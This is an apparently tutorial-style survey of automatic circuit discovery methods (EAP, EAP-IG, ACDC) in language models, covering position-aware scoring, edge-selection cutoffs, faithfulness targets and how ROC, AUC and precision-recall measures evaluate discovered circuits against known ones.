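EAP and EAP-IG normally give each edge one score for the whole prompt by summing its effects across token positions, although the edge may do different things at different positions. If patching the edge would lower M by 5 at one position and raise it by 5 at another, the two effects cancel. The sum can also favour an edge with small effects at many positions. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of 12 positions scores 12, which is higher than the score of an edge with an effect of 10 only at the position that determines the model's output.

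Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this changes the ranking for IOI in GPT-2 small. To test for cancellation, they compared adding signed scores across positions with adding absolute ones. To test for the build-up of small effects, they compared the sum of the absolute scores with the largest score at any position. As a control, they kept the method the same and changed the sample of prompts. The table shows the share of edges in the top 1% that differed:

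| Comparison | Edges that differed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum against absolute sum | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Absolute sum against largest value | 17.5% | 3.6% |

The top 1% contains about 325 edges, so either choice replaces more than 50 of them. The differences shrink further down the list but are still about 12% in the top 10%, compared with roughly 2% for the controls. The ranking therefore depends on how the scores are combined, but these figures don't show which ranking is right.

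The position-aware version of EAP scores each edge separately at every position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head reads from earlier tokens, which ordinary EAP doesn't separate. To do this, it replaces one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. The change in the head's output is therefore exact, and only its effect on the rest of the network is an estimate.

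Averaging these scores over a dataset requires each position to play the same role in every prompt. Unlike Greater-Than prompts, ordinary sentences don't all have the same layout. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts. A language model can produce the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits, which supports keeping positions separate.

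### Changing the backward pass

Attribution scores can also be too low because attention compensates for a patch. An attention head uses a function called softmax to turn its raw scores for different tokens into weights that add up to 1. Lowering one token's raw score shifts weight to the others. If those tokens carry the same information, the head's output hardly changes.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In their example, a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens carry values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the raw score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only when both scores are removed.

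The gradient has the same blind spot. If s_j is the weight on token j and g_j is the output's sensitivity to that weight, the gradient for the token's raw score a_j is

∂M/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

For the first token, the term for the second is zero because both have the same sensitivity, and the term for the third is zero because the third has no weight. This happens often in practice. Among the most influential 1% of attention weights, Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

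Their method keeps the EAP formula but changes how the backward pass computes the gradients. It makes three changes:

- It recalculates the softmax with flatter weights. Tokens that carry different information then have more influence, and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- It holds the scale factor in layer normalisation constant. Otherwise, removing one component makes the others look larger and hides part of the loss.
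- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product at X = 3 is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 360.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the last change is only a rough correction, because a component may affect the query much more than the key, or the reverse.

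On a benchmark covering several models and tasks, the method averaged 2.13 on CPR, the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. It scored about the same as EAP-IG on CMD, which measures distance from perfect faithfulness when edges are ranked by absolute score. Edin and colleagues suggest that its advantage on CPR may come from separating helpful edges from harmful ones more reliably.

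Zhang and Wang got the opposite result when they tested the method as an estimate of single patches. It was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 55% against 18% on IOI in GPT-2. The results don't conflict, because the altered gradients estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. Edin and colleagues say that whether this is the right quantity depends on the causal question, and that their method assumes a patch always affects all the interacting scores. A high score can therefore help in choosing a circuit, but it doesn't predict the effect of patching that edge alone.

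## How the cutoff determines which components are kept

Attribution patching scores every edge in the model, and the researcher must then choose a rule for which edges to keep. With the same scores, one rule can produce a working circuit while another produces a set of edges that never connects the input to the output. ACDC needs no separate rule because it decides on each edge during the search, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold τ.

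### Rules for selecting edges

The simplest rule is to keep every edge whose absolute score reaches a fixed threshold. A suitable threshold depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between tasks. Syed and colleagues published example circuits with cutoffs of 0.077 for IOI, 0.244 for Docstring and 0.009 for Greater-Than. An edge with a score of 0.1 would be kept in the IOI and Greater-Than circuits but not in the Docstring circuit.

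The cutoffs differ partly because the tasks use different output measures. Greater-Than uses a difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, while the other two tasks use logit differences, which have no upper limit. But rescaling wouldn't make the cutoffs agree. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that corrupting the whole prompt lowers the logit difference on IOI by 3.77 and the probability difference on Greater-Than by 1.27. The published cutoff is about 2% of that drop for IOI and about 0.7% for Greater-Than. The cutoffs for IOI and Docstring also differ by a factor of three, even though both tasks use logit differences.

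In their main experiments, Syed and colleagues sorted the edges by absolute score and kept the top k instead of setting a threshold, repeating this for every value of k. For a single list of scores, the two rules are interchangeable, since any threshold leaves some number of edges. They differ across tasks or models, because a fixed k gives circuits of the same size whether a behaviour depends on few edges or many. The same k can also be a very different share of each model's graph, as 100 edges is 7% of the Docstring model's graph but only 0.3% of GPT-2 small's.

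Both rules apply to each edge separately, so they can keep an edge into a node without keeping any edge out of it. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by building the circuit backward, starting with only the logits. At each step, the algorithm looks at the unused edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from. After n steps the circuit has n edges, and every node in it has a path to the logits.

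Suppose the highest-scoring edge in a model runs from the input to node a and scores 0.9, but a has many outgoing edges that each score 0.1 or less. Node b has an edge from the input that scores 0.3 and an edge to the logits that scores 0.4. All other edges score below 0.1. The top two edges, input → a and b → logits, don't form a path from the input to the logits. Greedy growth adds b → logits and then input → b, which completes a path but leaves out input → a. It can't add that edge until it has added one of a's low-scoring outgoing edges.

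Hanna and colleagues found that greedy growth gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges, but it doesn't necessarily find the best connected circuit of a given size. They think finding that circuit is probably NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

Another approach is to fix the performance instead of the size. The researcher builds larger and larger circuits, measures the faithfulness of each, and keeps the smallest one that reaches a target. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They tried 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then up to 1,000 in steps of 100, and went as far as 2,000 if no circuit had reached the target by then. The result is the smallest circuit for one set of scores, so a better ranking might reach the target with fewer edges. The search can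 also fail. On IOI, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% when the measure was the logit difference.

| Rule | What the researcher fixes | What varies between tasks | Do larger circuits contain smaller ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | Lowest absolute score | Size and faithfulness | Yes |
| Top k | Number of edges | Lowest score kept and faithfulness | Yes |
| Greedy growth | Number of edges | Lowest score kept and faithfulness | Yes |
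| Faithfulness target | Share of performance recovered | Size | Yes, if the order of adding edges is fixed |
| ACDC | Largest increase allowed per removal (τ) | Size and faithfulness | Not necessarily |

With the first four rules, a researcher can start from a small circuit and see which edges a looser cutoff adds. This doesn't work with two ACDC runs at different thresholds, because an edge in the smaller circuit may be missing from the larger one.

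### Removing disconnected edges

Growing the circuit greedily from the output ensures that every node has a path to the logits, but some nodes may have no path from the input. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete any node, other than the input and the logits, that has no incoming or no outgoing edges in the circuit. Deleting one node can leave another without incoming or outgoing edges, so they repeat this until no such nodes remain. This leaves only the edges that lie on a path from the input to the logits.

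As with ACDC's leftover edges, this doesn't change what the circuit computes as long as the removed edges carry corrupted activations. If the researcher patches with zeros instead, a node whose inputs are all zero may still produce a non-zero output, so deleting it could change the result.

Removing disconnected edges changes the reported size, sometimes drastically. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues built EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges and found that none of the edges lay on a complete path, so pruning removed them all. The model then ran entirely on corrupted activations, which gives a faithfulness of zero by definition. EAP's circuits remained completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, of which 807 remained after pruning. Of the 1,000 edges in the EAP-IG circuit, 916 remained, and 970 remained when EAP-IG used KL divergence.

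At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more edges with the circuit from measured patching effects than EAP-IG's did. The other two circuits were already quite faithful at that size, but EAP's performed poorly, mainly because it was missing the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. An empty circuit in this case is evidence that one essential edge was badly scored, not that the behaviour is spread across the whole model.

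### What ACDC keeps at different thresholds

For ACDC, the effect of the cutoff is easiest to see on Docstring, where Conmy and colleagues ran the algorithm at two thresholds with KL divergence as the measure. The table compares the results with the full model and the known circuit:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
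| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Known circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit looks much more like the known one. It contains five of the heads that researchers had identified by hand, plus a sixth that they later added to improve performance. But its logit difference is −1.7, so on average it favours a wrong variable name. The 258-edge circuit favours the right name and stays much closer to the full model. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether a researcher wants a readable diagram (higher) or a working model of the behaviour (lower).

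Head 1.2 (layer 1, head 2) appears only in the larger of these two circuits. The researchers who first studied the task described it as a supporting head that the behaviour doesn't strictly need. It also appears in a 98-edge circuit that ACDC found using the logit difference, with τ = 0.067. Its absence at τ = 0.095 therefore reflects a contribution too small to meet that cutoff, and readers shown only the 34-edge circuit could not tell that the head was involved.

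On IOI, a run at τ = 0.0575 kept nine attention heads, which all belong to the known 26-head circuit and were enough to perform the task. A run at τ = 0.00398 kept 443 edges. It recovered the two negative heads missing from the nine-head circuit, but also included heads outside the known circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The threshold isn't the only difference between these runs, because the nine-head run treated each head as a single node, while the 443-edge run split heads into query, key and value.

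Even so, the pattern fits how ACDC works. Lowering τ enough to keep the negative heads also keeps every other edge with a comparable effect, including some that have little to do with the task. Conmy and colleagues regard this as a weakness and call for methods that can find negative components at higher thresholds.

Ranking by absolute score avoids part of this problem, but a faithfulness target can reintroduce it. If the measure is the logit difference, adding a negative edge lowers the circuit's performance, so a circuit that omits negative edges reaches an 85% target with fewer edges. Hanna and colleagues raise a similar concern about hypernymy, a task in which the model names the category a word belongs to. EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges for this task, while circuits built from measured patching effects did worse. They warn that the EAP-IG circuit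 may have done better because it missed important negative heads.

### Choosing τ without a known circuit

A new task usually has no known circuit to help with choosing τ. Bayat Makou and colleagues faced this problem with their copying task. Each prompt consists of five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens and then the first five again. The model should then repeat the target.

For each of their five Pythia models, they ran ACDC at 11 thresholds from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², each about 2.5 times the one before. They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model on 225 held-out prompts and kept the circuits on the Pareto frontier, where no other circuit was both smaller and closer to the full model. An automatic filter then selected circuits with a divergence below 0.5, at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and a size within the range they expected for that model. A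 person chose one of the thresholds that passed.

The frontier eliminates thresholds that are plainly worse than another, but it can contain circuits of very different sizes, so the filter and the reviewer strongly influence the result. The chosen circuits for Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b had divergences of 0.485 and 0.499, just inside the limit, and a limit of 0.45 would have ruled out both.

To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers compared each chosen threshold with its neighbours on the list:

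| Model | Chosen τ | Edges at next lower τ | Edges at chosen τ | Edges at next higher τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.00158 | 590 | 436 | 295 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.00063 | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.00025 | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.00158 | 1,425 | 939 | 551 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.00063 | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 |

Circuits at the next lower cutoff are two to three times as large as those at the next higher cutoff. A single step in the cutoff changes circuit size by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8.

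The threshold τ mattered less for the study's main question, which was whether circuits found with tokens of one frequency also work for tokens of another. The researchers divided each circuit's average accuracy on the four frequency bands by its accuracy on the mixed prompts they had used to find it. Lowering τ by one step changed this ratio by at most 2.2 percentage points, and raising τ by one step changed it by at most 5.5. The conclusion that circuits transfer between bands therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold. However, the ratio doesn't measure circuit quality, because it stays the same if accuracy falls by the same proportion on both sets of prompts. It also doesn't help decide whether the Pythia-1.4b circuit has 1,197 edges or 3,770.

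Bayat Makou and colleagues used one τ per model for every frequency band, so that separate tuning couldn't cause differences between bands. Circuits still differed in size, averaging 2,567 edges in Pythia-1.4b for the rarest tokens in the main experiment and 2,024 for the most common. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the difference in size, a source of bias that the constant τ did not remove.

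On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the same procedure gave the same τ as on the copying task for Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, but a τ 6.3 times higher for Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m. A threshold that works on one task may be a reasonable starting point for another, but it needs checking even within a single model.

### Why EAP-IG did worse at the same size

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether EAP-IG could find circuits as good as ACDC's. For each ACDC circuit, they ranked all the edges by EAP-IG score and kept the same number of top-ranked edges as the ACDC circuit had. In the four larger models, these circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. To recover even half of the full model's accuracy in these models, EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges as ACDC, or 14% to 27% of the graph. EAP-IG does well on a benchmark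 of other tasks, so these results don't show that it performs poorly in general.

The researchers suggest that taking the top k edges leaves EAP-IG with disconnected pieces that can't work as a circuit. This is plausible because a missing connection reduced an EAP circuit to nothing in the subject–verb agreement case. But pruning removed only 84 of EAP-IG's 1,000 edges in that experiment. The model, task and selection rule were different, so this figure can't settle the question, but it gives some reason to doubt that disconnected edges explain such a large gap.

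The two methods also choose different edges. Their overlap, measured as shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit, ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. For circuits of equal size, this means that they shared 44% to 75% of their edges. Some of the edges they disagree on matter. EAP-IG ranked 20% to 32% of the edges that ACDC kept in all five conditions (the four bands and the mixed prompts) too low to include in a circuit of the same size, compared with 59% to 84% of the edges that ACDC kept in only one condition.

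The effects of bad rankings and missing connections are hard to separate, because a low score for one essential edge can cut off everything that depends on it. Edges that can substitute for each other can also cause problems unrelated to connectivity, since a top-k rule can drop both, while ACDC is more likely to keep one.

A direct test would rebuild the EAP-IG circuits by greedy growth, remove the disconnected edges, and keep adding edges until the circuits matched ACDC's in size. If accuracy then rose close to ACDC's, connectivity would explain most of the gap. If it stayed low, the scores themselves would be the problem. On present evidence, missing connections probably explain part of the gap, but the differences in ranking are too large to ignore.

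A compromise is to use the two methods in sequence. Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This combination matched the known Docstring circuit better than EAP alone. It restores some of ACDC's conditional testing and takes less computation than ACDC alone, but the researcher has to choose two cutoffs.

### The 85% target in recent studies

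Recent applications often use a faithfulness target of 85%. The number is a convention, and its meaning depends on how the study calculates faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues use

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the task, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. On IOI, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit with 85% faithfulness has a logit difference of 3.23, about 85% of the original.

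The result is very different when the corrupted prompt favours the opposite answer. In their gender bias task, the model continues sentences such as "The nurse said that" with a pronoun, and the corrupted prompt replaces the profession with "man" or "woman" to reverse the model's preference. Here b is 0.88 and b′ is −3.22. A circuit with 85% faithfulness recovers 85% of the distance between these values, but its logit difference is only 0.27, or 30% of the full model's on the clean prompt.

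The same target can also produce circuits of very different sizes, which complicates comparisons between tasks. Hanna and colleagues' hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on a task that involves naming the country a capital belongs to, while the capital–country circuit reached only 0.20 on hypernymy. The hypernymy circuit was much larger, and the researchers think its size helped it work on other tasks, so the difference in scores may not mean that one mechanism includes the other.

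*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used the 85% target to choose circuits for a model's preference between living and non-living nouns. For example, a model should predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". The paper ranked edges with EAP-IG, tested circuits from 30 edges upward, and kept the smallest one that reached the target. That circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

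Random circuits of the same size had faithfulness at least 85 percentage points lower in every model. Repeating the search with different samples of prompts gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. The selected edges are therefore neither arbitrary nor specific to one sample. The mechanism may be more compact in Qwen, or EAP-IG may just rank that model's edges better.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used the same target for whole components instead of edges. They studied how protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in a protein sequence, recognise repeated segments. They ranked attention heads and MLPs by absolute score and added them until faithfulness passed 85%. Exact repeats required about 14% of the components and approximate repeats about 17%, which they interpret as a sign that approximate repeats need additional processing.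 In a separate test that supports this interpretation, the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on approximate ones.

These percentages aren't comparable with percentages of edges, because keeping a component keeps all its connections, which makes a faithfulness target easier to reach. When Bayat Makou and colleagues restored every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one already in the circuit, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

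The studies also average faithfulness differently. Punzo and colleagues calculate a faithfulness ratio for each pair of prompts and then average the ratios, while Pomerants and colleagues average the model's scores before dividing. Averaging the ratios gives a lot of weight to pairs that the model barely distinguishes, because their denominators are close to zero. Punzo and colleagues limit this effect by using only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5.

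Scores and circuits vary from run to run, so some researchers add a further cutoff based on how often a component appears. Pomerants and colleagues analysed only the attention heads that their method selected consistently across runs, which left 149 of the 1,152 heads in the larger of their two models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the edges selected in most of their runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

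The result also depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in to be kept. In the copying task, the core shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of it on their own, with the lowest figure in the largest model.

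## How an ROC curve scores a method over all cutoffs

Comparing two discovery methods at one cutoff each can mislead, since a method may look worse only because its cutoff was too strict. If a task has a known circuit, a researcher can instead try every cutoff and check each resulting circuit against the known one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the results, and the area under the curve (AUC) reduces them to one number.

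### Counting right and wrong edges

Conmy and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a classification problem, with the edges of the known circuit in one class and all other edges in the other. A true positive (TP) is an edge that appears in both the discovered circuit and the known one. A false positive (FP) appears only in the discovered circuit. If the known circuit has P edges and the rest of the graph has N, then

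true-positive rate = TP / P

false-positive rate = FP / N

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method kept. The false-positive rate is the share of the other edges that it wrongly kept.

Each cutoff gives one point on the plot, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. The strictest cutoff keeps nothing and gives (0, 0), while the loosest keeps everything and gives (1, 1). The curve for a perfect ranking goes straight up to the top left corner before it moves right, while the curve for a random ranking stays close to the diagonal.

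The answer key can also come from training a model to contain a known circuit, rather than from analysis by hand. *InterpBench* (2024) uses the AUC to compare ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on small models trained this way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built mainly on ordinary language models, but it includes one such trained model, for IOI, and reports the AUC for it. Nobody knows for certain which edges are right in the ordinary models.

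### An example with eight edges

Suppose a graph has eight edges, three of them in the known circuit, and a method ranks them in, in, out, in, out, out, out, out. Lowering the cutoff adds one edge at a time:

| Edges kept | Edge just added | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | in | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | in | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | out | 1/5 | 2/3 |
| 4 | in | 1/5 | 1 |
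| 5 | out | 2/5 | 1 |
| 6 | out | 3/5 | 1 |
| 7 | out | 4/5 | 1 |
| 8 | out | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises to 2/3, moves right to 1/5, rises to 1 and then runs along the top. The area under it consists of two rectangles:

AUC = (1/5 × 2/3) + (4/5 × 1) = 14/15 ≈ 0.93

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen in-circuit edge outranks a randomly chosen other edge. Here, three in-circuit edges and five others make 15 pairs, and only the pair made up of the third and fourth edges is in the wrong order. Counting pairs therefore gives the same AUC, 14/15.

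The two calculations agree because each step to the right adds one edge from outside the circuit. The strip under that step has width 1/N, and its height is the share of in-circuit edges that rank above the new edge. The areas of the strips therefore add up to the fraction of pairs that are correctly ordered.

If two edges can have the same score, the definition that Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, uses counts a tie as half a correct pair:

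AUC = P(s_in > s_out) + ½ P(s_in = s_out)

If the third and fourth edges had tied, the AUC would be 14.5/15, or about 0.97. Both edges would enter the circuit at the same cutoff, so the curve would rise diagonally between two points instead of going right and then up.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order leaves it unchanged. This removes the need to find comparable score thresholds for tasks whose output measures have different scales. It also means that if EAP overstated every effect by a factor of two, its AUC would be the same.

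Taking absolute values changes the order of the edges, because it moves strongly negative edges from the bottom of the list to the top. The same scores can therefore have one AUC when ranked by signed value and another when ranked by absolute value. With signed ranking, reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1. The AutoCircuit library ranks edges by absolute score for its ROC curves, as the code in auto_circuit's *Measure roc* shows.

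### Why ACDC's curve is different

Syed and colleagues got a whole ROC curve from one run of EAP, because every top-k circuit from its ranking is a point on the curve. Each ACDC search gives only one point.

To draw a curve, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and kept the runs on the Pareto frontier of the two rates. They joined these points with what they call pessimistic segments, which run horizontally to the next point's false-positive rate and then rise to its true-positive rate. The plotting code in auto_circuit's *Roc plot* draws the same kind of step.

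Suppose ACDC runs on the eight-edge graph at three thresholds. The strictest run keeps two edges, both right, and gives the point (0, 2/3). The loosest keeps all three right edges and two wrong ones, giving (2/5, 1). The middle run keeps one right edge and two wrong ones, giving (2/5, 1/3). The middle run is off the frontier, so it drops out. The pessimistic steps then give an area of

(2/5 × 2/3) + (3/5 × 1) = 13/15 ≈ 0.87

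A straight line between the two remaining points would give 14/15, the same AUC as the full ranking, so the difference comes entirely from the gap between the points. More thresholds might fill that gap, so the AUC depends partly on how many runs the researcher can do. Drawing the curve in steps means assuming the worst about circuits that ACDC never produced, but discarding the poor middle run favors ACDC, since a researcher without an answer key wouldn't know to ignore it.

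The earlier example of two edges that back each other up showed that ACDC's circuits at different thresholds need not come from a single ranking. ACDC's AUC therefore can't be interpreted in terms of pairs either. It measures the best trade-offs ACDC achieved over several runs.

How a researcher builds the curve can change which method scores highest. In their main comparison, Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joined the points with straight lines. In a graph of 262 edges, the median size in their test set, the two smallest circuit sizes allow no edges. They repeated the comparison with a cutoff at every distinct score for the methods that rank edges, and with 16 settings for ACDC. ACDC rose to the highest median AUC. They still prefer the fixed sizes because they compare all methods at the same circuit sizes.

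### What the AUC hides when few edges are in the circuit

The false-positive rate divides by the number of edges outside the known circuit, which is usually very large. On IOI, this number is 32,923 − 1,041 = 31,882, so a false-positive rate of 1% lets in about 319 wrong edges. If the method has found half of the known circuit at that point, it has about 521 right edges. Its precision, the share of the kept edges that are right, is

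precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 520.5 / (520.5 + 318.8) ≈ 62%

The same point on the ROC curve can mean something very different on another task:

| Task | Right edges at 50% recall | Wrong edges at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 521 | 319 | 62% |
| Docstring | 19 | 13 | 58% |
| Greater-Than | 131 | 327 | 29% |

A method with 90% precision at 50% recall would have a false-positive rate of about 0.18% on IOI and 0.045% on Greater-Than. Both tasks use the same graph, so the difference comes from the size of the known circuit. On an ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, both points would be less than a fifth of a millimetre from the left edge.

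In an extreme case, a method can have a high AUC even though its top-ranked edges are all wrong. Suppose a method ranks 1,041 wrong edges first on IOI, then all 1,041 right ones, then everything else. Each right edge is below 1,041 of the 31,882 wrong edges, so the AUC is 1 − 1,041/31,882, or about 0.967. But a circuit of the correct size would contain no right edges. On Greater-Than, the same failure with 262 wrong edges ranked first would give an AUC of 0.992.

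Tan and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from graph-structured data, to predict which edges belong to a circuit, and tested it on 16 models with built-in circuits. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. The network's median AUC was 0.946, but when they limited its circuits to the size of the known ones, its median precision was only 0.534 and its median recall 0.462. ACDC and EAP had better precision and recall, although their median AUCs were slightly lower.

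The AUC also understated the effect of a change to the network. Removing the step that passes information between connected edges lowered the median AUC by only 0.020, to 0.926. For the small circuits, precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300, a drop of about a third in each.

Imbalance is less severe for nodes than for edges. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%, so a false-positive rate of 1% among heads would admit only about one wrong head. Conmy and colleagues also drew node-level curves, which they consider fairer to methods that select whole components. But a node-level curve can't show whether the method connected the heads correctly.

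### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve replaces the false-positive rate with precision, which makes wrong edges near the top of the ranking much more visible. Average precision summarises the curve by averaging the precision at each point where a right edge enters the circuit. In the eight-edge example, precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average is 11/12, or about 0.92.

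Two rankings with the same AUC can differ on this measure:

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision | Right edges in top 2 | Right edges in top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in, out, in, in, out, out, out, out | 13/15 | 0.81 | 1 | 3 |
| in, in, out, out, in, out, out, out | 13/15 | 0.87 | 2 | 2 |

Each ranking has two pairs in the wrong order, so both have the same AUC. The second has higher average precision because its mistakes come later. The second ranking is better for someone who wants two edges, but the first is better for someone who wants four.

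McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that precision-recall curves are not always better than ROC curves when one class is rare, although machine-learning researchers often say they are. Correcting the order of two neighbouring items raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the list (1/15 in the eight-edge example), but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top. Which area is preferable therefore depends on which mistakes matter, and McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value one correction above another without a particular use in mind.

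For someone who wants a small circuit, mistakes among the highest-ranked edges matter most, because those edges will be in the diagram. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also describes wrong edges as generally more of a problem in practice than missing ones. Yet missing edges were the more common error in its tests on InterpBench models, making up 72% of EAP's errors and about 75% of EAP-IG's. Precision does not count missing edges, so it needs to be read together with recall.

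Precision-recall areas are also hard to compare between tasks. A random ranking has an expected ROC AUC of 0.5 on any task, but its expected precision is about the known circuit's share of the graph, which is 3.2% for IOI and 0.8% for Greater-Than. An average precision of 0.3 would therefore be a much larger improvement over chance for Greater-Than than for IOI.

### Youden's J and the left edge of the curve

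Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests, scores a single cutoff:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

On the plot, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal. It is 0 for a circuit that contains the same share of the right edges as of the wrong edges, and 1 for a circuit that contains all the right edges and no wrong ones. In the eight-edge example, J reaches its maximum of 4/5 at four edges, so a researcher using J to choose a cutoff would keep four.

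This choice works less well when few edges are in the circuit. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that J is highest where the slope of a smooth ROC curve is 1. At that point, raising recall by one percentage point also raises the false-positive rate by one percentage point. On IOI, this adds about 319 wrong edges for about 10 right ones. Choosing the cutoff by J can therefore add up to 31 wrong edges for each right one gained on IOI, and up to 125 on Greater-Than.

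One possible IOI circuit has 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so its J is 0.499, and about 94% of its 552 edges are right. Another has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its J is 0.75, but only 34% of its roughly 2,427 edges are right. Most people looking for a readable diagram would choose the first circuit, despite its lower J.

J also helps explain why the AUC is so insensitive to small circuits. Baranovski proves that the AUC equals ½ plus the average of J over all cutoffs, with every share of items kept weighted equally. In the eight-edge example, the values of J for one to seven edges are 1/3, 2/3, 7/15, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Dividing their sum, 52/15, by the eight edges and adding ½ gives 14/15 again.

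On IOI, this average gives a circuit of 20,000 edges the same weight as one of 200. Circuits no larger than the known one account for only 3.2% of the cutoffs and would add just 0.016 to the AUC even with a perfect ranking, so almost all of the score comes from circuits too large to be useful.

One remedy is to calculate the area only up to a small false-positive rate. Baranovski suggests another remedy, averaging J with weights that reflect the decisions a user would make. A researcher who wants a circuit of 100 to 300 edges could average over only those sizes. The weights should apply to circuit sizes rather than raw scores, because scores from different methods are on different scales.

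If the researcher needs a circuit of a particular size, precision, recall and J all rank the methods in the same order, because with k edges kept, each additional right edge replaces a wrong one and improves all three. Any IOI circuit of 100 edges lies within the leftmost 0.32% of the ROC plot, so the useful comparison is how high each method's curve rises in that range. A method with a lower curve there can still have the higher AUC if it does better further right, but those gains come from edges that the 100-edge circuit leaves out.

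## What the ROC comparisons found, and how far the known circuits can be trusted

Published AUCs for circuit discovery range from almost perfect to worse than random, sometimes for the same method on the same task. Much of this variation comes from the choice of output measure, replacement activations and the known circuit used as the correct answer. These choices can matter as much as the method.

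### ACDC against two pruning methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods adapted from research on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. These were HISP, the gradient-based score for ranking nodes, and subnetwork probing, which gives every node a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 a node keeps its clean output, at 0 it takes its corrupted output, and values in between give a blend. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while switching off as many nodes as possible. Rounding the final masks to 0 or 1 gives a circuit. A parameter λ controls how strongly training favours small circuits, so each λ gives one point on the ROC curve, as each τ does for ACDC.

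With corrupted activations, the edge-level AUCs were:

| Task | Output measure | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 |
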